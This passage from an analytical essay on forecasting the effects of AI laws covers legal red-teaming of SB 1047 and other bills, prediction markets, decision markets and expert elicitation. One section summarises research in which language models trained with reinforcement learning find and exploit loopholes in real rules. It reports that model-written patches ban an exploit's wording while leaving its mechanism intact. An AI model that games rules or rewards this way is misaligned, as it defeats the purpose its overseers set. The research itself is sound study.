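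The developer seems to have the stronger argument in the first two rows. In the third, the bill listed its four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive", so a prosecutor could still point to the outage.

Under the text, the prosecutor also had an easier route than the one Chilson chose. The attorney general could seek a penalty for any violation that caused bodily harm or property damage, with no $500 million minimum, and a careless protocol was a violation even if no critical harm followed. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the carelessness caused the outage, but would not have to argue that $400 million in damage was close enough to $500 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold and $50 million for one that cost $500 million. Damages would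 be added to the penalty.

Chilson's evidence that enforcers behave this way is the FTC's case against Facebook. A university researcher passed data from about 50 million Facebook profiles to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, in breach of Facebook's terms. Chilson knows of no evidence that this injured any user. But Facebook was already under a consent order, so the FTC could allege a series of procedural failures, and Facebook settled for $5 billion. The case shows that an enforcer can do this, but Chilson does not say how often the FTC has pursued a company in this way over someone else's misconduct. The settlement was also unprecedented, which makes it a poor guide to typical settlements.

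### An official who wants to stop AI

In the second scenario, the officials in charge want to halt new AI models, and no accident has happened. The spring 2024 version of the bill required developers to certify a "positive safety determination" to a new state regulator before training. A California Senate committee analysis defined this as a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude any "hazardous capability" in the model. A hostile official could have declared that no certificate counted until the regulator accepted it, which would have turned a filing requirement into a licensing requirement.

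By August the legislature had removed the certificate, and developers only had to "transmit" their protocol. It also dropped the new regulator's power to set requirements before release, the criminal penalties, the fees, and a rule that could have extended the law to smaller models with similar performance. Chilson writes that many of these changes answered objections that the bill's supporters had dismissed as fanciful. This is good evidence that a hostile reading can improve a bill, although critics may not deserve all the credit, since a California Assembly committee described its own amendments as clarifying and strengthening the text.

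Chilson thought that a determined official could still use the final version to investigate a protocol and ask a court to stop development in the meantime, or to declare in guidance that no openly released model could satisfy the duty of reasonable care. He also wrote that a new Board of Frontier Models could redefine which models the law covered "without clear limits", which the text does not support. From 2027 a state agency could change the threshold for computing operations with the Board's approval, but the $100 million minimum was in the statute itself, so officials could not have reached a newly trained model that cost $50 million.

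### The supporters' reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, made this point about the $100 million minimum in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024). He added that reasonable care is the default standard in common law, the judge-made law that already governs negligence, and that the bill did not require developers to prove their models safe. If he is right, a lawyer could have sued the developer over the outage without SB 1047, and the bill should be judged only on what it would have changed. Chilson also thinks existing liability law constrains AI developers, but he argues that SB 1047 would have changed access to documents. A plaintiff in an ordinary lawsuit must present a plausible case before seeing the defendant's documents, while SB 1047's enforcers would have had many of them already.

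Commenters on another copy of *Guide to SB 1047* argued over whether the bill could be abused politically. One imagined Governor Newsom pressing the attorney general to shut down Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, over its posts, and implied that the attorney general would give in. Another replied that the attorney general could try this in court but would probably lose, because the bill defined its harms so specifically. The reply listed weapons, mass casualties and $500 million in damage, but left out the bill's category of other harms of comparable severity, which a red-teamer would have examined first.

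### Predictions that nobody can score

Chilson predicted that SB 1047, if it passed, would cost tens of millions of dollars in compliance and auditing and would probably delay the release of the largest models by three to six months. He called its effect on safety unknowable. The delay forecast is usable because anyone could have compared release dates. The cost forecast is vaguer because he did not say how many companies or years it covered, and he showed no calculation that a critic could correct.

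Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention overzealous prosecutors. The veto settled the prediction markets on whether he would sign, but Chilson's forecasts were conditional on the bill becoming law, so they can't be checked. The office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, responded that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Red-teamers who look only for ways a bill could be abused can miss the risk of leaving those companies unrestricted.

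California enacted a successor, SB 53, in 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* describes the law's thresholds, and a California Assembly committee analysis lists the late amendments, one of which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
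|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Damage threshold | $500 million, or comparable severity | $1 billion |
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |

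Experience with SB 53 can show what publishing a framework costs, whether it delays releases, and whether the attorney general uses published frameworks as a starting point for investigations, as Chilson expected under SB 1047. It cannot show how a prosecutor would have used a duty of reasonable care, because SB 53 doesn't impose one. Prosecutors also have less motive to use SB 53, since its $1 million maximum penalty is a tenth of the smallest maximum in the outage example. If nobody abuses SB 53, Chilson may have been wrong about SB 1047, or legislators may have left out the parts he warned about.

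### Companies that look for a way out

Companies have reasons to read a law creatively. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, examined the EU AI Act from a company's perspective, after it was enacted but before most of its duties applied. They looked for "avoision", conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, and kept a strategy only if it obeyed the letter of the Act, defeated the Act's purpose and saved the company money.

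Some of the strategies take a product outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a company could have a person sign off on every output and argue that the software only gives advice, although people tend to follow such advice even when it is wrong. Other strategies use exemptions, for instance by labelling commercial work as scientific research. The rest move a product into a category with lighter rules. A company could market software for schools, a high-risk use, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Chrysler did something similar with American vehicle rules. It imported a car as a passenger vehicle to avoid a tax, then removed the rear seats so that the car counted as a light truck under environmental rules.

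Yew and colleagues concede that there is little record yet of companies doing any of this under the AI Act. Their estimate of companies' incentive to do so also depends on disputed cost figures. They cite compliance costs of up to €400,000 and 17 percent of development costs, the figures behind Mueller's estimate of €10.9 billion. If compliance costs €6,000 to €7,000 per system, as the Commission estimates, many companies would find it cheaper to comply than to redesign a product around a loophole.

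### Two red-team readings from 2026

A bill can also do damage when a well-meaning actor responds to it cautiously. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for good-faith security researchers, reviewed ten state bills and laws in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026). Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506 would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" that kills or seriously injures more than 100 people or does over $1 billion in damage. No authorised security test causes anything close to that much harm. But a developer has to limit what its model can do before any attack, and a request from a tester hired to probe a company's systems can look the same as one from a criminal. The developer's lawyer has a reason to refuse both, to avoid difficult questions at the next audit.

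The disclose.io analysis calls that last step an inference and notes that developers' filters existed before the bills. In July 2026 staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were investigating an intrusion when commercial models blocked their requests, so they ran an openly available model on their own machines. The bills would therefore mostly give developers a reason to keep their filters strict. The analysis also completes the procedure with a redraft, recommending Connecticut's definition, under which a cyberattack must involve access "without authorization", and a sentence saying that the law does not require developers to restrict authorised testing. In August the Michigan bill was before a House committee, and the Illinois bill had been in another since April 2025.

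*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, applies the method to a federal bill. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors stated in their press release that today's models can automate research, so a prosecutor could quote them to show that the bill already covers those models. The bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

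The sponsors might not consider all of this a flaw. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules in place, so they plainly want to stop some current work. The word "possess" is harder to explain as part of a pause, because a hospital that keeps a copy of such a model on its own servers also seems to possess it. A red-teamer has to know what legislators intended before calling a broad reading an abuse.

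### Trying a draft on real companies

Chilson played every part in his scenarios himself, whereas policy prototyping uses real participants, who try to follow a draft rule and report where they got stuck. In 2022, Meta's Open Loop programme asked AI companies to work through some of the draft AI Act's requirements and judge how clear and feasible they were. appliedAI tried to classify 106 real systems under the same draft for a similar purpose. It could not place 42 of them, and those cases showed a drafting problem more precisely than an invented scenario could.

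Prototyping is better at finding confusing wording than ways to evade a bill. Participants volunteer, no regulator can fine them, and a company that has spotted a profitable loophole has no reason to demonstrate it. The organiser may also have a stake in the law, as Meta did when it ran prototyping exercises on the AI Act.

In a tabletop exercise, people play the agency, the company and the court and work through an invented incident. Chilson's outage would suit this kind of exercise. The person playing the developer would object that the update would have failed anyway, and would then have to decide whether to fight or settle. Chilson's argument depends most on that decision, but he assumed its outcome.

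### Searching for loopholes with language models

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model could find real loopholes by itself. They took 32 real rules with known loopholes and removed the amendments that had closed them. Without ever telling the model to look for loopholes, they asked it to write a strategy for someone subject to each rule. A second model simulated and scored the result. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of what scores well, and after each round they banned the exploits that had worked.

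The model's strategies matched 61 percent of the amendments that regulators or courts had made, and 91 percent of the strategies matched at least one. For airline tickets, one plan matched nine of ten amendments, including those against "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller books a longer, cheaper trip and gets off at the stopover. For drug patents, the model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that Congress has still not closed.

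These numbers probably overstate how well the method would work on a new bill. Hidden-city ticketing is famous, so the model's training data probably described it. The researchers also built each simulation from a rule whose loopholes they already knew, which nobody can do for a bill that has not passed. Sampling many strategies from the model without the special training found 54 percent of the amendments, so most of the success did not depend on that training. In 20 fictional settings with planted loopholes, sampling did better than the special training, at 61 percent versus 52 percent. Liu and colleagues describe the output as hypotheses that human experts must check.

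Two of their side results are useful to anyone drafting a law. Multiplying the penalties by up to twenty delayed the first exploit, but the model still found most of the loopholes. Model-written patches often banned the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, which is a risk for human redrafts too.

Models did less well in 2025 studies that gave them legal texts but no simulator. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) tested six leading models on puzzles written by legal experts, and even the best had only modest success. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could analyse a contradiction in the US tax code when an expert pointed to it, but struggled to find it unaided. The researchers got reliable results when the model translated the statute into formal logic and an ordinary program checked it. *Can AI expose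 tax loopholes?* (2025) took the same approach and found that the translation was the bottleneck.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme had more encouraging results in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They asked models to check tax strategies, fill gaps in them and invent new ones, and one model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence about what a legislature could do with a current model.

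### What could happen and what will

Better searching gives legislators a longer list of things that could go wrong, but it does not tell them which items to worry about. Chilson's outage needs several things to happen in turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.3 chance of a large incident involving a covered model while the law is new, a 0.4 chance that the prosecutor then goes after the developer, and a 0.25 chance that the developer settles or loses, at a cost of $500 million. The expected cost is

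0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 × $500 million = $15 million

That is no more than the tens of millions that Chilson expected in routine compliance costs, so routine compliance might matter more than the risk of prosecution. If each probability is twice as high, the expected cost is $120 million and prosecution probably matters more. Chilson's essay does not help a legislator choose between these estimates, because he defends his scenarios as edge cases that red-teamers should consider.

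The choice of which bills to red-team is another source of bias, since a motivated reader can find an alarming interpretation of almost any statute. Chilson acknowledges that he opposed SB 1047 from the start, and Reason's writers rarely support new federal departments. A reader commenting on Chilson's essay suggested a non-partisan foundation devoted solely to red-teaming legislation. It could look for ways to evade a bill as well as for overreach, and report how many of its past warnings had come true.

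Legislators can act on a warning without knowing its probability if the fix is small and doesn't weaken the bill. Copying "without authorization" into the definition in Michigan's bill would take a few words and preserve the bill's protection against real attacks. Deleting "comparable severity" from SB 1047 would have weakened that bill, because the attorney general would have had no claim over a grave harm that the drafters had failed to imagine. To decide whether to delete the phrase, legislators would have needed to know how likely such a harm was and how likely a prosecutor was to stretch the clause.

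## The case for prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

Forecasters offer the probabilities that red-teamers leave out. They argue that people learn from their mistakes when they state a probability, find out what happened and get a score. A commentator who writes that a bill "could chill innovation" can't learn this way, because no outcome would prove the claim wrong.

The best evidence for prediction markets and forecasting tournaments comes from a tournament on world affairs that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them and pooled their forecasts. The team's forecasts beat the official control group's by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. About an hour of training made volunteers roughly 10 percent more accurate over the following year.

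Markets have a similar record. Twenty-two scholars, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, argued in *Science* in 2008 that market prices could improve on standard forecasts. They cited elections, a company's printer sales and the weather, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). These events recur, so forecasters soon learn how accurate they are. AI laws are new and their effects take years to appear, so this record is weaker evidence for forecasts about them. Supporters can answer that legislators have to act on somebody's opinion, and that it is better to rely on people whose error rate is known.

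### How prices and opinions become a probability

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 17 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 25 percent chance expects to gain 8 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10 percent sells. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so people read 17 cents as a 17 percent chance. The price is roughly an average of traders' opinions, weighted by how much each will risk. Traders risk real money on Kalshi and Polymarket and mostly play money on Manifold.

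Forecasting tournaments such as Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative ask people for probabilities directly, without trading, and combine the answers. They usually take a median or an average, often giving more weight to recent forecasts or to people with better records.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

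SB 1047 gives a worked example. On 20 September 2024, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* showed a 77 percent chance of a veto, a 17 percent chance of a signature and a 6 percent chance that the bill would become law unsigned. That made 23 percent for the bill becoming law. Newsom vetoed it nine days later, so the score was

(0.23 − 0)² = 0.053

The obvious alternative, a forecast based on how often bills are vetoed, would have been much worse. The Senate had approved the final bill by 30 votes to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and an online post, *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, put the base rate for vetoes at about 15 percent. A forecaster using that rate would have given the bill an 85 percent chance of becoming law and scored 0.72. Manifold's traders evidently knew something about this governor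 and this bill that the base rate left out, though a single question is weak evidence of skill.

The score also rewards honesty. If a person believes the chance is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the best report is q = p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.3 and reports 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting zero to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30.

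The benefit of pooling is also arithmetical. Say three people give 10, 30 and 80 percent for an event that does not happen. They score 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, or 0.247 on average, while their average forecast of 40 percent scores 0.16. The difference of 0.087 equals the variance of their three answers. The difference equals the variance whatever the outcome, so a crowd's average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. It can still score worse than the best member, and pooling gains nothing if everyone gives the same wrong answer.

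### What people have forecast about AI laws

Most of the money has been bet on whether a bill will pass. Polymarket's contract on SB 1047 drew $554,000 from 519 traders, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session*, a sweepstakes market with cash prizes, had 103 traders.

Forecasters were also right that Congress would not regulate AI before 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* AI before that date? The crowd's forecast was 4 percent on 1 May 2025, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and 1 percent when the question closed. Kalshi's contract stood at 6 cents when Quiver Quantitative reported a volume of 93,613 since May 2024, and later at 1 cent, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation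 becomes federal law in 2025*. Polymarket's version had 499 traders and a volume of $110,000 according to Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, or $128,900 according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025*. These forecasts come close to a perfect score of zero, but a person who answered "no" to every question about Congress would score exactly zero here.

On the EU AI Act, the questions concerned dates and contents.

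- Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) before 25 May 2024 ended at 16 percent, and the answer was no. It drew 40 forecasters, against an average of 156 for the site's older questions.
- PhilippSchoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act*, asked Metaculus users for a date. The 55 forecasters settled on 30 May 2024, nine days late.
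- RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models*, asked about the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The crowd reached 99 percent, and the Act does regulate them.

Far fewer people have forecast what happens after a law passes. In Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, five traders bet on whether the EU would announce an agency to oversee the AI Act before 2025. The price was 32 percent at one point, and the answer was yes, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.46. In Manifold's *When will the third draft of the EU AI Act*, three traders forecast when the third draft of the Act's code of practice would appear. The code helps makers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act.

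Enforcement has attracted a little more interest. On Metaculus, 85 forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that the European Commission would designate at least one general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk, which would subject it to the strictest duties for such models (*Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model*, 2025). But the question was open for only one day in November 2025. In May 2026, 11 traders on Manifold gave a 63 percent chance of an enforcement action against a leading AI developer that year (*Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*). The EU's AI Office could not yet enforce the duties on such developers, because its powers took effect only on 2 August (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

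The table groups 21 questions opened on these platforms since December 2021 by which of the six possible targets each one forecasts. The list is only a sample, because anyone can open a question on Manifold, but the questions are heavily concentrated on some targets.

| Target | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, including its date and the text passed | 16 | Will SB 1047 become law? |
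| Survival of the text | 1 | Will Congress override California's SB 53 by November 2028? |
| Timing | 1 | When will the EU code's third draft appear? |
| Enforcement | 3 | Will EU authorities act against a leading developer in 2026? |
| Compliance | 0 | |
| Costs or benefits | 0 | |

All five Kalshi and Polymarket contracts in the sample concern passage. Two of the other passage questions are about whether Congress will block state AI laws, so they also bear on whether those laws survive. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025* had 61 traders, and that attempt failed. In March 2026, 13 traders in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* put the chance at 24 percent. Manifold's question on which companies would sign the EU code comes closest to a compliance forecast, but signing is voluntary.

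### Markets that depend on the bill passing

Legislators mainly want to know what a bill would change, and Robin Hanson's decision markets are designed to estimate this. Traders bet on an outcome in two markets, one where bets stand only if the government adopts a policy and one where they stand only if it does not. The exchange refunds the bets in the market whose condition is not met. Hanson has proposed "futarchy", a system of government in which elected representatives define national welfare and then adopt the policies that traders in these markets expect to increase it.

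A decision market could price Chilson's prediction that SB 1047 would delay model releases. One market would estimate the chance of delays if the bill passed, and the other the chance if it failed. It would be a mistake to treat the difference between the two estimates as the effect of the bill, as an invented case shows.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a serious AI incident before the vote. The bill passes 80 percent of the time after an incident and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Companies delay releases 70 percent of the time after an incident and 20 percent of the time otherwise, *whether or not the bill passes*. In 1,000 such futures, the expected counts would be as follows.

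| | Bill passes | Bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incident (200 futures) | 160, with delays in 112 | 40, with delays in 28 |
| No incident (800 futures) | 80, with delays in 16 | 720, with delays in 144 |
| All futures | 240, with delays in 128 | 760, with delays in 172 |
| Chance of delay | 53% | 23% |

Well-informed traders would therefore price delays at 53 cents if the bill passes and 23 cents if it fails. Both prices are correct, even though the bill has no effect on delays. In each of the first two rows, the chance of delay is the same in both columns, 70 percent after an incident and 20 percent without one. The prices differ by about 31 points because the bill usually passes in futures where an incident has already frightened everyone, including the companies.

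The error can even reverse the sign of the apparent effect. If the bill *reduced* the chance of delay by ten points in every future, the first price would fall only to 43 cents, and legislators would still see a 21-point increase.

Hanson replies that the distortion shrinks if trading continues until just before the decision and the decision makers can trade too. This works in the example because once everyone knows whether the incident has happened, both markets trade at 70 cents or both at 20. It helps less when legislators want the forecast months earlier, while they can still redraft the bill. Traders could instead bet on delays separately for futures with and without an incident, but someone would first have to think of the incident and every other event that could affect both the vote and the companies. Deciding at random would remove the distortion, but no legislature will do that.

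Manifold users opened markets of this kind on SB 1047. One gave a 12 percent chance that, if the bill passed, at least two AI organisations would shift operations out of California and cite the bill as the reason. That wording is meant to make the cause part of the question, but it relies on companies being truthful about their motives. Another market, listed beside Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047*, was on whether AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026 if the bill became law.

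Because of the veto, neither condition was met. The same will happen to most conditional markets on state AI bills, since only 12 percent of the 2025 bills became law. A trader who studies such a bill carefully can therefore expect to get only the stake back about seven times in eight.

### Few traders, long waits and loose terms

A prediction market's price means little unless people trade on both sides, and the AI contracts for 2026 have had few traders. On 3 June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026* showed Kalshi's price at 17 percent, with $31 traded in the previous day and $7,123 since the contract opened. The contract's terms, Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, let one member hold a position of up to $25,000, more than three times that total. Polymarket's contract on a US AI safety law before 2027 stood at 30 cents in May with no recent trades, according to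 Orrery. Orrery's *The market moved* later recorded a fall of seven cents in one day, to 23 cents, and listed a volume of $151.51. That fall may have reflected one trader's change of mind, which a legislator could mistake for news about Congress.

Long waits distort prices even in busy markets. Suppose a "no" contract costs 90 cents on an event three years away that everybody considers impossible. A buyer would receive $1 in three years, but 90 cents in a savings account at 4 percent would grow to $1.01. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, nobody has a reason to buy, and the market can keep showing a 10 percent chance. Tournaments avoid this problem, but forecasters wait just as long for a score. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, roughly the time many laws need to show effects.

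Early forecasts about Congress were worse than late ones. While the EU agency market was still open, Manifold also listed the question "Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?" at 43 percent, compared with the 4 percent that RAND's crowd gave in May 2025. The two questions may have had different terms, so a change of opinion may explain only part of the gap.

Courts can take longer than a forecast allows. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America* grades a 2025 prediction that President Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The order came within two months, but the Court had not ruled by the time of grading, and the graders admit that "litigation clocks are unkind to twelve-month predictions." The prediction also included no probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for it.

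A forecast's probability applies to the exact terms of the question, and the headline can mislead. In 2025 Congress passed a law touching on AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Robinhood explains that the act did not count for the Kalshi contract because it restricts publishing such images but does not regulate the creation, training or use of language models. The traders' 1 percent estimate was right for the contract, but it did not mean that Congress would ignore AI.

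Vague wording is a bigger problem in questions about implementation, because officials can act in many ways short of a fine. The 63 percent forecast of EU enforcement counts a formal request for information as enforcement, so a letter asking a company for documents would be enough. When one trader asked which Chinese developers were covered, the answer depended on how the AI Office would classify them. The question about an EU agency probably resolved yes because of the AI Office, which is a department of the Commission, not an agency. The blog Astral Codex Ten's 2026 forecasting contest, hosted on Metaculus, includes a question about "an AI safety federal statute or executive order", though the two have very different legal force.

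Even a market with carefully written terms can measure the wrong thing. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028* resolves "no" if California repeals or substantially rewrites the law first, so a low price would not mean that SB 53 is likely to survive. To forecast that, forecasters would need a question on whether companies will still have to publish a safety framework in November 2028, under any statute.

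Someone also has to decide how a question resolves when the outcome is unclear. Kalshi's staff do this on their exchange. On Polymarket, according to Orrery, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide when the published source is ambiguous. A panel that forecasters had accepted in advance could settle broader questions, such as whether a law's audits found any real faults. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion, which is a fair substitute for predicting the outcome itself only if they trust the panel's members.

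### Language models as forecasters

Language models could ease the shortage of forecasters, since one can answer a thousand questions about a bill for less than it costs to attract three traders to a single question. Metaculus already included bots' predictions in its 35 percent forecast on the Commission, and the Astral Codex Ten contest accepts bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, tests how well AI models forecast with a benchmark called ForecastBench. It uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so that a model cannot have learned the answers in training. Half come from platforms such as Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and RAND's, and half from data series such as economic statistics. In October 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better). "Superforecasters", people with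 outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. Models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public, and the institute's trend line projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

These scores cover a mixture of subjects, and the platforms' questions on AI law are mostly about whether bills will pass. A model that has learned that Congress passes few bills will do well on those, but there are hardly any resolved questions to test whether it can predict how many employers will comply with an audit rule.

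Replacing a small crowd with many copies of one model would not restore the benefit of pooling forecasts. That benefit equals the variance of the answers, and copies of one model, or models trained on much the same data, tend to give similar answers. If ten bots give answers of 30, 31 or 32 percent, averaging them improves the score by less than 0.0001.

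## The case for structured expert judgement

Ten specialists with different careers can disagree for good reasons, unlike ten copies of one language model. A former inspector knows how long an agency takes to bring its first case, an employment lawyer knows what clients do when a new duty arrives, and an auditor knows which records a small firm is likely to keep. Supporters of structured expert judgement think such specialists are the best available source of forecasts about a new law, since nobody has data on a law that has not yet taken effect and hardly anyone bets on compliance.

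An expert at a hearing typically gives one opinion in front of colleagues, with no range, and nobody checks later whether it was right. Supporters of structured expert judgement claim that the same expert will do better in private, giving numbers and ranges under rules the organiser set beforehand. They do not ask legislators to trust experts in general. The difficulty, according to *Expert Elicitation*, an article on Roger Cooke's method, is that people turn to experts when data and models cannot supply the answer, so they usually have little to check the experts against.

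### Three procedures

In a Delphi study, an organiser sends questionnaires over two or more rounds to experts who do not know who else is taking part. Between rounds, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and asks whether they want to change their answers. Anonymity lets a junior official contradict a famous professor, and lets the professor back down without embarrassment. But experts may still move towards the middle because they dislike standing out. Some organisers therefore run a "Policy Delphi", which uses anonymous rounds to map disagreements rather than produce a consensus.

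The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private answers but lets the experts talk. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, gives the order of the steps:

1. The organiser recruits a diverse group.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organiser combines the estimates and shows the experts how theirs compare.
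4. The group discusses the differences with a facilitator.
5. Each expert gives a private second estimate, and the organiser combines these.

Each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. The group discussion that follows is useful mainly for catching misunderstandings. For example, one expert may have counted every employer in the state, while another counted only those that use hiring software. After the discussion, each expert makes a second estimate. The experts don't have to agree, because the organiser averages these second estimates.

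*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested the protocol on forecasts of 14 future physical and biological events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. The groups' pooled judgements were almost always more accurate than those of individuals. Unlike the effects of AI bills, though, the reef outcomes were known on schedule and did not depend on what officials decided.

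Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, adds a test of the experts. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Besides the organiser's own questions, the experts answer about ten "seed" questions. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) describes these as questions from the experts' own field with answers that become known. For a hiring-audit bill, one seed question might be what share of employers in a researcher's sample had posted the audits New York City requires.

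The organiser then computes two scores, which Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The calibration score measures whether the true values fall where the expert's percentages imply they should. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an answer of "between 0 and 100 percent" is always correct but gives no information. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration usually get a weight of zero.

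### Three experts and one compliance rate

Suppose an organiser tests three experts on ten seed questions each, then asks them what share of firms will comply with the invented audit bill. All the numbers in this example are invented except the calibration scores, which are calculated from the test results. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect, on average, 0.5 true values to fall below their low value, 4.5 between low and middle, 4.5 between middle and high, and 0.5 above high.

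| Expert | Where the ten true values fell | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight | Estimated compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former inspector | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 69% | 20% |
| Employment lawyer | 2, 4, 4, 0 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 30% | 40% |
| Law professor | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.3% | 75% |

The calibration score comes from a statistical test that compares the observed shares with the expected ones. For the inspector, the mismatch is

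2 × 10 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89

If the inspector's percentages were exactly right, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 83 percent of the time (from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom), so the score is 0.83. The supplement to *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines the score the same way. The professor's ranges were narrow and missed six of the ten true values, and a well-calibrated expert would almost never miss that many.

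With equal weights, the combined estimate is (20 + 40 + 75) / 3, or 45 percent. With performance weights it is 26 percent, because the professor's estimate gets very little weight. (Cooke's method combines the experts' whole distributions, but the mean of the result is the weighted average of their means.) A legislator might accept a bill if 45 percent of firms are expected to obey it but reject it if the estimate is 26 percent, so the choice of weights could change how they vote.

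Ten questions are not many to base this on. If one of the two true values that fell below the lawyer's ranges had instead fallen above its range, the lawyer's calibration would have been 0.83 and the combined estimate 31 percent.

Cooke's supporters have evidence that the weights help. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. That comparison favours performance weights because it scores them on the same seed questions used to set them. When the researchers set the weights with 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. The researchers could rarely test the forecasts the studies were meant to produce, because nobody had observed the outcomes.

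### What experts predicted about nudges

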